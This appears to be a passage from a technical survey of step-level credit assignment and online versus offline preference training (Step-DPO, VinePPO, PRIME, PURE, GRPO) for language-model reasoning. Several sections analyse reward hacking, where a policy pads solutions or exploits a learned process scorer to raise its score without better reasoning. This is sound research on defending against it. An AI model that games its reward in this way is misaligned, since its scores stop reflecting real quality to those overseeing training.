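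Later work mostly changed what scores the steps and how many of them enter the loss. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model to weight every step, not only the first wrong one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a version of KTO that uses both step and outcome feedback, and a version of stepwise DPO that uses a language model to judge the steps of long traces.

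### Per-step DPO as a form of reinforcement learning

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, give the clearest account of why such pairs help. Suppose both responses in a pair share an opening drawn from the fine-tuned model, and the choice between the two next steps depends on the difference in their advantages. They prove that DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as

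$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;e^{A_i/\beta}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $y_i$ is a step. This objective is called advantage-weighted RL. It resembles supervised fine-tuning, except that each step counts in proportion to $e^{A_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the four steps of the failed bakery solution get weights of 2.7, 0.61, 0.007 and 0.61. The policy learns to imitate the good first step of a failed solution and almost ignores the third.

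"Equivalent to RL" needs qualifying here because the advantages come from the fine-tuned model, or from a policy built on it, and stay fixed while the new policy trains. This gives one round of improvement over a known starting point, whereas PPO and GRPO keep updating their advantage estimates as the policy changes.

The experiments also depart from the theorem. Setlur and colleagues mostly used a simpler method, in which the chosen response is a complete correct solution and the rejected one is a failed solution cut off at its worst step. The two need not begin with the same steps. To find the worst step, they estimated the chance that at least one of five continuations would succeed. This measure makes a critical error stand out more. In the bakery example, the small drop at step 2 shrinks from 0.05 to less than 0.01, while the drop at step 3 grows from 0.50 to 0.76.

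One study trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Per-step DPO improved performance about as much as supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Ordinary DPO on whole solutions did not improve on the fine-tuned model, even with $\beta$ tuned.

An answer checker accepts any solution with the right final answer, even if it contains misleading steps that can harm training. Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into solutions that still ended correctly, then fine-tuned a model on them. The fine-tuned model did worse than the model that had written the solutions.

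*GPO* (2025) proves a similar equivalence and concentrates training on critical steps. Its DPO version scored 1 to 7 points higher than plain DPO on seven test measures. So choosing where the pair splits has also helped outside the original experiments, though the size of the benefit varies a lot.

### Ranking whole solutions by their steps

Step scores can also be used to choose which complete solution is preferred. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled continuations from intermediate points of solutions by a Llama-2-7B model, counted how many succeeded, and trained a process reward model on the counts. For each step, the reward model predicts the probability that enough continuations from that step would succeed, and the product of these probabilities is the complete solution's score.

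With these scores, two correct solutions can form a preference pair if one has much sounder steps. Jiao and colleagues added such pairs to the usual right–wrong pairs and trained with the ordinary DPO loss, so the step scores affect only the choice of pairs. Because the step scores are multiplied together, longer solutions score lower even when their steps are equally sound. A solution with four steps at 0.95 scores 0.81, while one with 20 steps at 0.95 scores only 0.36.

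On LogiQA-v2, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the fine-tuned model scored 45.5%, DPO on right–wrong pairs 53.1%, and DPO with the extra pairs 55.5%. They then ran a second round from that last model with four methods, giving PPO and GRPO the same process reward model together with the answer labels:

| Second-round method | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor | Training time on four H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
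| DPO, right–wrong pairs | 56.7% | 61.0% | under 16 hours |
| DPO, with process-ranked pairs | 57.3% | 61.8% | under 16 hours |
| PPO, with process rewards | 56.2% | 61.2% | over 40 hours |
| GRPO, with process rewards | 57.3% | 61.7% | over 40 hours |

Process-ranked DPO and GRPO used the same starting model and source of rewards, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence about the update rule. They tied, and DPO took at most two-fifths as long as GRPO. But the model dates from 2023 and wrote short, structured solutions, so we can't infer from this result how the methods would compare on traces of 20,000 tokens.

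Adding process-ranked pairs did little for mathematics once the model was good at it. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct scored 46.3% on MATH after ordinary DPO and 46.8% with the extra pairs, and its GSM8K score hardly changed. The gains in code were also small. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with additional pairs of partial programs, ranked by how well their continuations did on unit tests. The model scored 16.9% on APPS, a set of programming problems, compared with 16.3% after ordinary DPO. On the newer LiveCodeBench, it scored 22.9% with either method, the same as before either was applied.

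### Step advantages inside PPO

VinePPO applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It keeps PPO's clipped objective but replaces the critic with value estimates from sampled continuations, which the policy does not train on. All the tokens in a step share that step's advantage.

Kazemnejad and colleagues first tested whether a 7-billion-parameter critic could pick the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same partial solution. For most of training it did little better than chance, even though it explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes and so looked well trained by the usual statistical measure. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, while the errors of sampled estimates shrank. This helps explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping the critic.

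VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and DPO-positive when used to train RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. DPO-positive is a DPO variant that discourages lowering the probability of the chosen response. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger.

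The comparison with GRPO and DPO-positive was less even. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, but that count excludes the continuations VinePPO also sampled. GRPO could have used the same compute for larger groups. The solutions were also short, and sampling continuations takes the least compute when solutions are short.

Newer methods look for a step signal that takes fewer resources to produce. SPRO, in Zhang's account, deletes a step and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Its reported training efficiency is 3.4 times that of GRPO. A similar measure did not help in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), which trained small video-language models with GRPO and rewarded steps that the answer depended on. One run improved the model's ability to point to the right evidence by 0.017 on a 0-to-1 scale, but repeating the baseline with another random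 seed changed the score by 0.015. Spreading the process reward over the tokens of each step made training worse at full weight, but training was stable at a weight of 0.3. The runs were short and used only two or three seeds, so a small benefit could not be ruled out.

### PRIME and PURE

PRIME, a method from 2025, gets a reward for every token without step labels or continuations. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict whether complete responses are right or wrong. The prediction depends on the response's total log-ratio, and each token's share of that total becomes its process reward:

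$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The trainer adds these token rewards to the checker's score and updates the policy with RL. The scoring model continues to train on the policy's new responses to keep up with changes in the policy.

The formula also underlies DPO's implicit token-level credit and has the same weakness. The final grade constrains only the sum of the rewards over a response, so the reward may not go to the decisive step. Zhang describes two related methods, iStar and ITPO, that extract step-level credit from models trained with DPO.

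PURE, also from 2025, changes how step scores combine. The standard choice in RL is to add up future rewards. Suppose a process reward model scores a solution's four steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. They total 2.8. If the policy adds six harmless sentences that each score 0.9, the total rises to 8.2, and the mistake is still there. PURE takes the minimum instead:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{t'\ge t} r_{t'}\Big]$$

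Here $r_{t'}$ is a step's score, and the value of a partial solution is the expected score of the worst step still to come. Both versions of the solution now have a value of 0.1. According to Zhang, this makes it harder for a policy to offset an error with safe, high-scoring steps.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the same intuition to training the process reward model itself. The model learns to identify faulty steps from final-answer labels alone, on the assumption that a chain of reasoning is only as sound as its worst step. The paper criticises earlier methods trained on such labels for not tying credit to whether a step is correct.

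### Step-DPO against GRPO on longer traces

Most of the 2024 comparisons only cover solutions of up to a few hundred tokens. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They fine-tuned three base models on about 80,000 examples made from DeepSeek-R1's traces, then trained each one with DPO, Step-DPO or GRPO on the same problems.

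This version of Step-DPO compares two possible next steps by the estimated chance of success after each, instead of asking a judge to find the first error. It keeps the pair if the better step's chance is at least about one and a half times the other's. It estimates these chances by generating eight continuations of each partial solution, often with a smaller and faster model, and creates new pairs in each of four rounds.

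| Base model | Test | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| | Average of four tests | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 36.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| | Average of four tests | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 32.4% | 42.6% | 42.0% |
| | Average of four tests | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

The four tests cover mathematics, science and logic. Step-DPO beat DPO by 6 to 8 points on average and by 10 or more on AIME. The DPO runs also used four rounds of fresh samples, so the age of the data cannot explain the gap. Average scores for Step-DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point, although GRPO scored higher on MATH-500 for all three models, with a lead of 4.1 points for Llama.

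Step-level pairs seem to recover most of the performance that a preference loss gives up on longer traces, but they do not clearly outperform GRPO, which learned only from the final answer. The methods used equal data but different amounts of compute, and Step-DPO needed extra continuations to score its steps. All three models were small, and 8,192 tokens is about a third of R1's average trace length on AIME 2025.

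Xiong and colleagues got higher average scores (54.2%, 66.2% and 66.1%) with a system that adds a planner to write a short description of each step before the model carries it out. This system changes how the model reasons as well as how it learns. In the Llama version, replacing Step-DPO with DPO lowered the average from 66.1% to 55.3%, so the step-level pairs mattered there too.

### The case against step scores

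DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. Xiong and colleagues list several difficulties based on that experience. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels are noisy and human ones are expensive. A learned reward model also invites reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that scores well without being good, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

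Defining steps is a real problem for human annotators, but a much less serious one for methods based on the chance of success. That chance, $V(s)$, is defined after any token, so a trainer can cut a trace at line breaks or at fixed intervals. A bad cut may put a mistake and its correction in the same step, which makes the signal less precise, but the score is still meaningful.

Reward hacking is a stronger objection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. The best reply is to avoid a learned scorer. VinePPO's values come from continuations and an answer checker, so a policy can't raise them with sentences that merely look rigorous. Adding extra steps doesn't help either, because the exact advantages of a solution's steps always add up to its final reward minus the chance of success at the start.

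Methods that keep a learned scorer can reduce the risk of reward hacking but not eliminate it. PURE's use of the minimum step score removes the reward for padding, but a policy can still learn to write wrong steps that score well. PRIME updates its scorer during training, which may correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. Step-DPO's pairs are fixed within a round, so the policy cannot search for the scorer's weaknesses at every update, but it can still learn any mistakes in the pairs.

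Learned scorers also generalise poorly. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench, a test of error-finding, on which trained process reward models did worse than ordinary prompted language models outside their training distribution. The paper therefore uses a general-purpose model, with no training for scoring, to score the steps of tool-using agents. Such a model may generalise better, but its scores are still unverified judgements.

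The hardest objection to answer is that step scores may be unnecessary. R1-Zero did well on AIME with only one score per response, at a far larger scale than any of the step-level experiments here. Zhang thinks a single score works reasonably well for one continuous piece of reasoning, where few decisions are critical, but much less well for agents that act over dozens of turns. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. Uniform credit therefore goes mostly to steps that matter little, which favours step scores, but this may be harmless if errors on unimportant tokens cancel out.

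DeepSeek's experience is therefore good evidence against training a large model on a learned process reward model. It is weaker evidence against step-level credit in general, because it does not show how sampled continuations or step-level pairs would perform at the same scale.

### When a trace corrects itself

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and start again. Suppose a model initially has a 0.50 chance of solving the bakery problem, then writes 3 × 12 = 32. If it usually rechecks its arithmetic, its chance might fall only to 0.40. It then writes "wait, that should be 36", which raises the chance to 0.65, and reaches the right answer. The advantages are −0.10 for the mistake, +0.25 for the correction and +0.35 for the remaining steps.

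This credit assignment is sensible because the slip gets a small penalty and the correction gets a larger reward. The model also can't gain by making mistakes on purpose and correcting them, because the total is fixed at +0.50. A model that rarely rechecks would get a far larger penalty for the same slip, and a larger reward when it did recover. The scores therefore depend on the policy's current ability to recover, and labels computed early in training can become too harsh as that ability improves.

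Methods that look for incorrect steps handle self-correction worse than methods that estimate each step's chance of success. The original Step-DPO starts only from solutions with wrong final answers, so it never trains on a correction that led to the right answer. It also rejects the first error in each solution, even if the model corrected that error and failed because of a later one. Setlur and colleagues instead target the step with the lowest chance of success, which would pass over an error the model had already corrected.

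PURE's use of the minimum step score has a similar problem. If the scorer gives the slip 0.1, the whole trace is worth 0.1 from the start, even if the model recovers. Judging a chain of reasoning by its weakest step is sound for a finished proof, but a reasoning trace also contains attempts the model has abandoned, which no longer support the answer.

Even methods based on the chance of success can misjudge steps in long traces. A continuation that starts late in a trace may hit the token limit before it finishes, and the checker then counts it as a failure. A useful but long correction could therefore look harmful just because it leaves too few tokens to finish. Trainers can reduce this bias by allowing continuations more tokens, which takes more compute.

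Xiong and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, since their models learned from R1's traces and they chose pairs based on the chance of success. In the 100 failed traces they examined by hand, the first error could occur almost anywhere. Their AIME results suggest that this way of choosing pairs works on material where self-correction is common. But they do not score recovered and unrecovered errors separately, so the gain might come mostly from preventing mistakes rather than repairing them.

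## Fixed training pairs or fresh samples

A fixed set of preference pairs records the mistakes a model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts at the bakery problem contain the error 3 × 12 = 32. Of the other 60, 5 multiply 16 by 4 instead of dividing, and 55 are correct. Suppose DPO then removes the first mistake, so that all 100 new attempts reach the division. If the error rate at that step is unchanged, about 8 fail there, up from 5. Every failure in this fresh batch shows the division error, but only one in nine of the pairs built from the original attempts does.

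As before, $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. It is one in online training, more than one in semi-online training, and unlimited in offline training. Refreshing the reference model in the loss is a separate choice, although some experiments change both together.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the idea of coverage exact, using the largest ratio between a response's probability under a policy and its probability under the reference model:

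$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

Here the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ generated the stored responses. Global coverage means that one finite $C$ works for every possible policy $\pi$. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for online RL.

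A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the reference model writes a right trace half the time and a wrong one half the time, except that once in a million attempts it repeats a single word until it runs out of tokens. A few thousand stored pairs will almost certainly not include the repetition. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses in the pairs, so these two policies have the same loss:

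| | Right trace | Wrong trace | Repetition | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Policy B | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90% | 12.1 |

The loss doesn't push the policy towards the repetition or away from it. Online RL would penalise the repetition, because it estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples, and nine in ten of policy B's samples would be repetitions. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 1.2, more than the reward for a right answer.

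A language model can't literally satisfy global coverage. "Every possible policy" includes one that always writes the same strange response, so the reference model would have to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. There are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so $C$ would have to be at least that large. DPO works in practice because a network shares its weights between responses. Song and colleagues show that this sharing can let DPO raise the probability of a good response that no pair contains, whereas without it DPO can raise the probability of a bad one by mistake. They also note that the $C$ for local coverage can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect online training to be safer, but no estimate of how much better it will do on a given task.

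The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model is fitted to the same fixed pairs. An answer checker is accurate on any answer the policy produces, so online RL on checked answers has weaker data requirements than the theorem assumes.

Some of the benefit of fresh samples doesn't require judging them. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to estimate the KL penalty. It beat DPO on summarisation and general chat tests.

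In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) treat coverage as changing during training. If one round of DPO moves the policy closer to the best one, the next batch of responses covers the best policy better, and the next round has a smaller error. In their setting, a learner restricted to samples from the initial model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while DPO with fresh batches needs about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, that is $10{,}000C$ pairs against $4.6C$.

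The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The policy must be a simple function of known features of each response, this function must be able to express the best policy, and the judge must follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities exactly. Each batch must also be larger than a threshold set by the coverage, so fresh sampling speeds up progress that has already begun but doesn't help a model that never writes a right answer. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler that is designed from the known features before training and guarantees convergence in two rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out all fixed data. Reasoning traces, however, have no obvious list of such features.

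The theory leaves out how often two checked answers form a usable pair, with one correct and one incorrect. If a model is right 5% of the time, two samples form such a pair in 9.5% of cases. The figure rises to 42% at a 30% success rate but falls to 18% at 90%. Fresh samples therefore become more useful as a weak model improves, but usable pairs become scarce once it improves further, as happened in Pang and colleagues' later rounds.

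### When online training should win

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins by proving that, under three assumptions, fitting a reward model and then running RL on it gives the same policy as DPO on the original pairs. The assumptions are that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, that training finds the true optimum of each loss, and that the policy class contains that optimum. Online training should not help in this case, because both methods maximise the likelihood of the same preferences. Fresh responses can't add information about what people prefer, since all the new labels come from a reward model fitted to the old pairs.

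They nonetheless found a consistent advantage for online training in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For online DPO, they sampled 25 new summaries per post, scored them with a reward model fitted to the offline pairs, and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data. Online DPO even improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

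They then tested other explanations for the gap. A second pass of offline DPO over its pairs did not close it, so extra training steps were not the cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely helped, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimisation easier. They accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap, partly because adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it.

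They favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to learn to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction. With limited data, the reward model is easier to learn accurately, and RL then searches for a policy whose routes it scores highly. DPO has to learn all the turns directly from the pairs.

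If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. Online DPO gained at most about one point when the summaries were only two words long, and nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To predict that score, a reward model would more or less have to encode the human summary, in which case it could also generate it.

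Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is decisive. Two-word summaries are also much easier to cover with a fixed dataset, so the coverage argument would also explain that result. The ROUGE-L result separates the two explanations better, but online training would also fail if the reward model had learned the score badly.

The argument seems to favour fresh samples even more when reasoning has an answer checker. The bakery checker only compares a number with 8, so it doesn't have to be learned from data. The puzzle about information is smaller too, because the checker's verdict on a new trace doesn't come from a model trained on the old pairs. Swamy and colleagues predict a wider gap on tasks that need longer planning, though they did not test such a task.

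They are sceptical of the traditional argument for online training, that a learner sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. A language model can't delete a token, so they doubt that the argument applies unless the model has some way to backtrack. Reasoning models can backtrack by writing "wait" and starting the step again. Fresh samples include the model's current mistakes and its attempts to correct them, whereas stored pairs can only train it to recover from mistakes it used to make.

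### Freshness varied on a single model

Lanchantin and colleagues put these expectations to the test on maths problems. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection with reference answers, and allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response. For DPO, they paired a randomly chosen right response with a randomly chosen wrong one. Their GRPO sampled eight responses per problem and dropped both the length normalisation and the division by the standard deviation, which makes it close to Dr. GRPO. The scores average 50 sampled answers to each test problem, with standard errors in brackets:

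| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) | 23.7% (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) | 28.8% (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) | 35.1% (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) | 31.4% (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) | 32.9% (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) | 33.6% (5.1) |

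Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO. Online DPO scored 5.0 points higher on MATH-500 (about 2.5 standard errors) and 3.2 points higher on the NuminaMath test (about 4 standard errors). The four methods with fresher samples scored too close together to rank. AMC23, a set of competition problems, is too noisy to separate any of the trained models. The standard errors account for randomness in sampling the test answers, but not for variation between training runs.

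Training with $s = 100$ did as well as with $s = 1$, even though the generator worked through 6,400 problems, at 64 per update, before it received new weights. So the samples had to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the current one. This also lets the generator prepare many responses in parallel while the learner trains.

Fresh samples may not account for the whole gap, however. In the maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generator for semi-online and online DPO, but kept it fixed for offline DPO. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from the initial model for the same $\beta$. In the chat runs, the reference stayed fixed for all three methods and offline DPO still came far behind, which suggests that fresh samples matter even without a moving reference.

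Those runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with a reward model. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both use a language model to judge open-ended answers, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length. The standard errors are 1.0 to 1.7 points for AlpacaEval, and the 95% intervals for ArenaHard extend about two points either way.

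| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4 judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

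Online DPO led GRPO in three columns and trailed it in the fourth, so their ranking depends on the test and the judge. All the methods with fresher samples beat offline DPO in every column. Samples could not be as old as in maths, because $s = 100$ proved too unstable. With batches of 32, though, 100 updates would have taken about three passes over the 1,000 prompts, so the cause may be the small dataset rather than the type of task.

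In the maths runs, using every possible right–wrong pair from a group was not noticeably better than using one random pair, and adding GRPO's loss to DPO's did not noticeably help either. The likelihood term that helped Pang and colleagues brought no benefit here, because the log-probability of the chosen responses, which the term is meant to keep up, did not fall much. GRPO was somewhat sensitive to group size, scoring 55.7% on MATH-500 with four responses per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. On this evidence, how recently the policy generated its training responses matters more than whether it trains on DPO's loss or GRPO's.

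### Chat and maths in the same model

Fresh samples make training more effective at raising whatever reward the trainer chose, including at the expense of other abilities. Lanchantin and colleagues measured this with online DPO, training on maths alone, chat alone, or both:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
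| Maths only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Chat training alone lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 12.4 points. The drop was even larger when chat training followed maths training, erasing the earlier gain and leaving the score well below the untrained model's. A model trained on chat first and then on maths did much better, keeping most of the maths improvement and scoring higher on the chat tests than before. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores rose because the tests include maths and code questions.

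Mixing the two kinds of prompt in every batch gave the best balance for maths, scoring within 1.4 points of the model trained on maths alone. But the runs also differed in number of prompts and in settings such as $\beta$, so the table supports the claim that the rewards can coexist more strongly than the claim that any particular order is best.

### Collapses and sudden divergence

The same experiments also revealed problems with online training. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on maths without refreshing the reference model, the trained model's responses became drastically shorter and its validation reward fell. Early in training, its shorter responses were more likely to be right than its longer ones, so the chosen response in a pair tended to be the shorter one. The model learned to give shorter responses, and because it also generated the next batch, the tendency could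 reinforce itself. Faster training made this collapse more likely. In stable runs, responses gradually grew longer.

In the chat runs, answers instead grew longer, because the reward model gives higher scores to long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues did not prevent this, but they used length-adjusted rewards to choose which saved version of each model to test.

Entropy, the randomness of the policy's next-token choices, also fell sharply in all the semi-online and online maths runs, with both DPO and GRPO, even while the average response length held steady. Offline DPO showed no fall, but only because entropy was measured on the generator's responses, which come from the original model in an offline run, so the trained model's entropy may have fallen too. The chat runs lost less entropy, perhaps because their rewards vary by degree rather than marking answers simply right or wrong. Adding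 a reward for entropy to the maths loss did not reliably keep entropy stable.

DPO runs also diverged without warning. Lanchantin and colleagues fixed this by adjusting a setting in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in PPO's clip). If $\epsilon$ is tiny, a gradient close to zero still produces a step of nearly normal size, and most of that step may be noise. They used an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$ for the maths runs, compared with $10^{-8}$ for chat. The larger value slows learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

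### A short burst of RL to collect better pairs

Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, propose a compromise that collects pairs only once, after a little online training. They run GRPO for $K$ steps, freeze the model, and sample eight responses to each of 1,500 MATH problems. For each problem with both right and wrong responses, they pair one of each, which yields about 700 pairs. They then use DPO to train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs. This separates the effect of the data from that of the GRPO training.

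They tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, GPU-hours | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | | 45.8% | |
| Offline DPO ($K = 0$) | 56.2% | 2.2 | 47.1% | 2.6 |
| DPO on pairs from $K = 150$ | 62.4% | 3.8 | 46.4% | 4.5 |
| DPO on pairs from $K = 500$ | 58.5% | 10.4 | 49.4% | 11.4 |
| DPO on pairs from $K = 1{,}000$ | 57.6% | 20.8 | 47.9% | 21.8 |
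| GRPO, groups of 2, 1,000 steps | 51.6% | 26.6 | 46.1% | 27.2 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, 1,000 steps | 53.2% | 52.2 | 47.5% | 54.2 |

In the main result, 150 steps of GRPO followed by DPO beat 1,000 steps of GRPO by 10.8 points in a seventh of the time. But offline DPO alone also beat GRPO, by 4.6 points. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite order, so the GRPO runs need a closer look.

GRPO solutions could be at most 384 tokens long. Verma and Ravindran report that about 52% of the Llama responses without a properly marked final answer had hit this limit mid-reasoning. The checker scored these as wrong, so GRPO was penalising sound but long solutions. The DPO pairs were generated with higher limits of 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. Small groups alone shouldn't have made GRPO fail, since Wu and colleagues trained successfully with groups of two, but they used 512 responses per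 update, whereas the batch settings here allow at most 32.

The Llama results can be checked directly against those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who trained the same model. Their GRPO raised its MATH-500 score by 10.7 points, compared with 0.3 here for groups of two and 1.7 for groups of four. Their offline DPO reached 53.7%, higher than anything in the Llama column. The training problems and test settings differ, but GRPO can evidently improve this model far more than it did in these runs.

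The Qwen baseline is also suspiciously low. Verma and Ravindran's untrained model scored 49.1% on MATH-500, while Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) list 76.4% for the same model in their study of iterative DPO. Even the best result here, 62.4%, is 14 points below that. Plausibly, much of the training taught the model to finish within the token limit and mark its answer in a form the checker could read. The GSM8K scores fit this explanation, since those problems are shorter and the best method only matched the untrained model's 90.9%.

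The timings also make the sevenfold saving uncertain. The $K = 1{,}000$ pipeline includes 1,000 steps of GRPO with groups of two, followed by sampling and DPO, yet it took less time than the 1,000 steps of GRPO did alone. Either the GRPO baseline ran under different conditions or the hours aren't comparable.

The results still support a smaller claim, that the source of the pairs mattered for Qwen. Pairs from the 150-step model gave 6.2 points more than pairs from the untrained one, with slightly fewer pairs and standard deviations or errors below one point over five seeds. Verma and Ravindran attribute this to "informativeness", meaning that the 150-step model was more often uncertain between right and wrong answers. Their evidence for this mechanism is weak. Two measures of uncertainty correlate with final accuracy at 0.25 and 0.37, but with only six values of $K$, a correlation must exceed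 about 0.81 to be statistically significant. The model with the second-highest entropy, at $K = 700$, produced pairs no better than those from the untrained model.

Verma and Ravindran's practical advice on fixed datasets is better supported. The model gave only wrong answers to two-thirds of the hardest MATH problems, and swapping them for easier ones raised the share of problems that yielded a pair from 26% to 47%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 had a similar effect. Anyone who can sample only once should choose problems that the model solves about half the time. They present their results as specific to limited compute, not as a judgement of well-tuned GRPO.

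### Whether GRPO needs fresh samples

Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO strictly online because the proof behind PPO's ratio relies on a separate advantage for each step, whereas GRPO gives the whole response one advantage.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE* instead builds on the condition given earlier, which the best policy near the current one must satisfy for every pair of responses, whichever model wrote them. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy at the start of an update, and define for each response

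$$a_i = r_i - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}$$

The condition then says that $a_i$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so a trainer can improve the policy by reducing the squared differences $(a_i - a_j)^2$ over all pairs in the group. At the start of the update, $\pi$ equals $\pi_t$, the logarithm is zero, and $a_i$ is simply the reward. The gradient for one pair is then

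$$\nabla(a_i-a_j)^2 = -2\beta\,(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

Summing the loss over all the pairs and taking one gradient descent step gives an update proportional to $\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. This is Dr. GRPO's update without the probability ratio and clipping.

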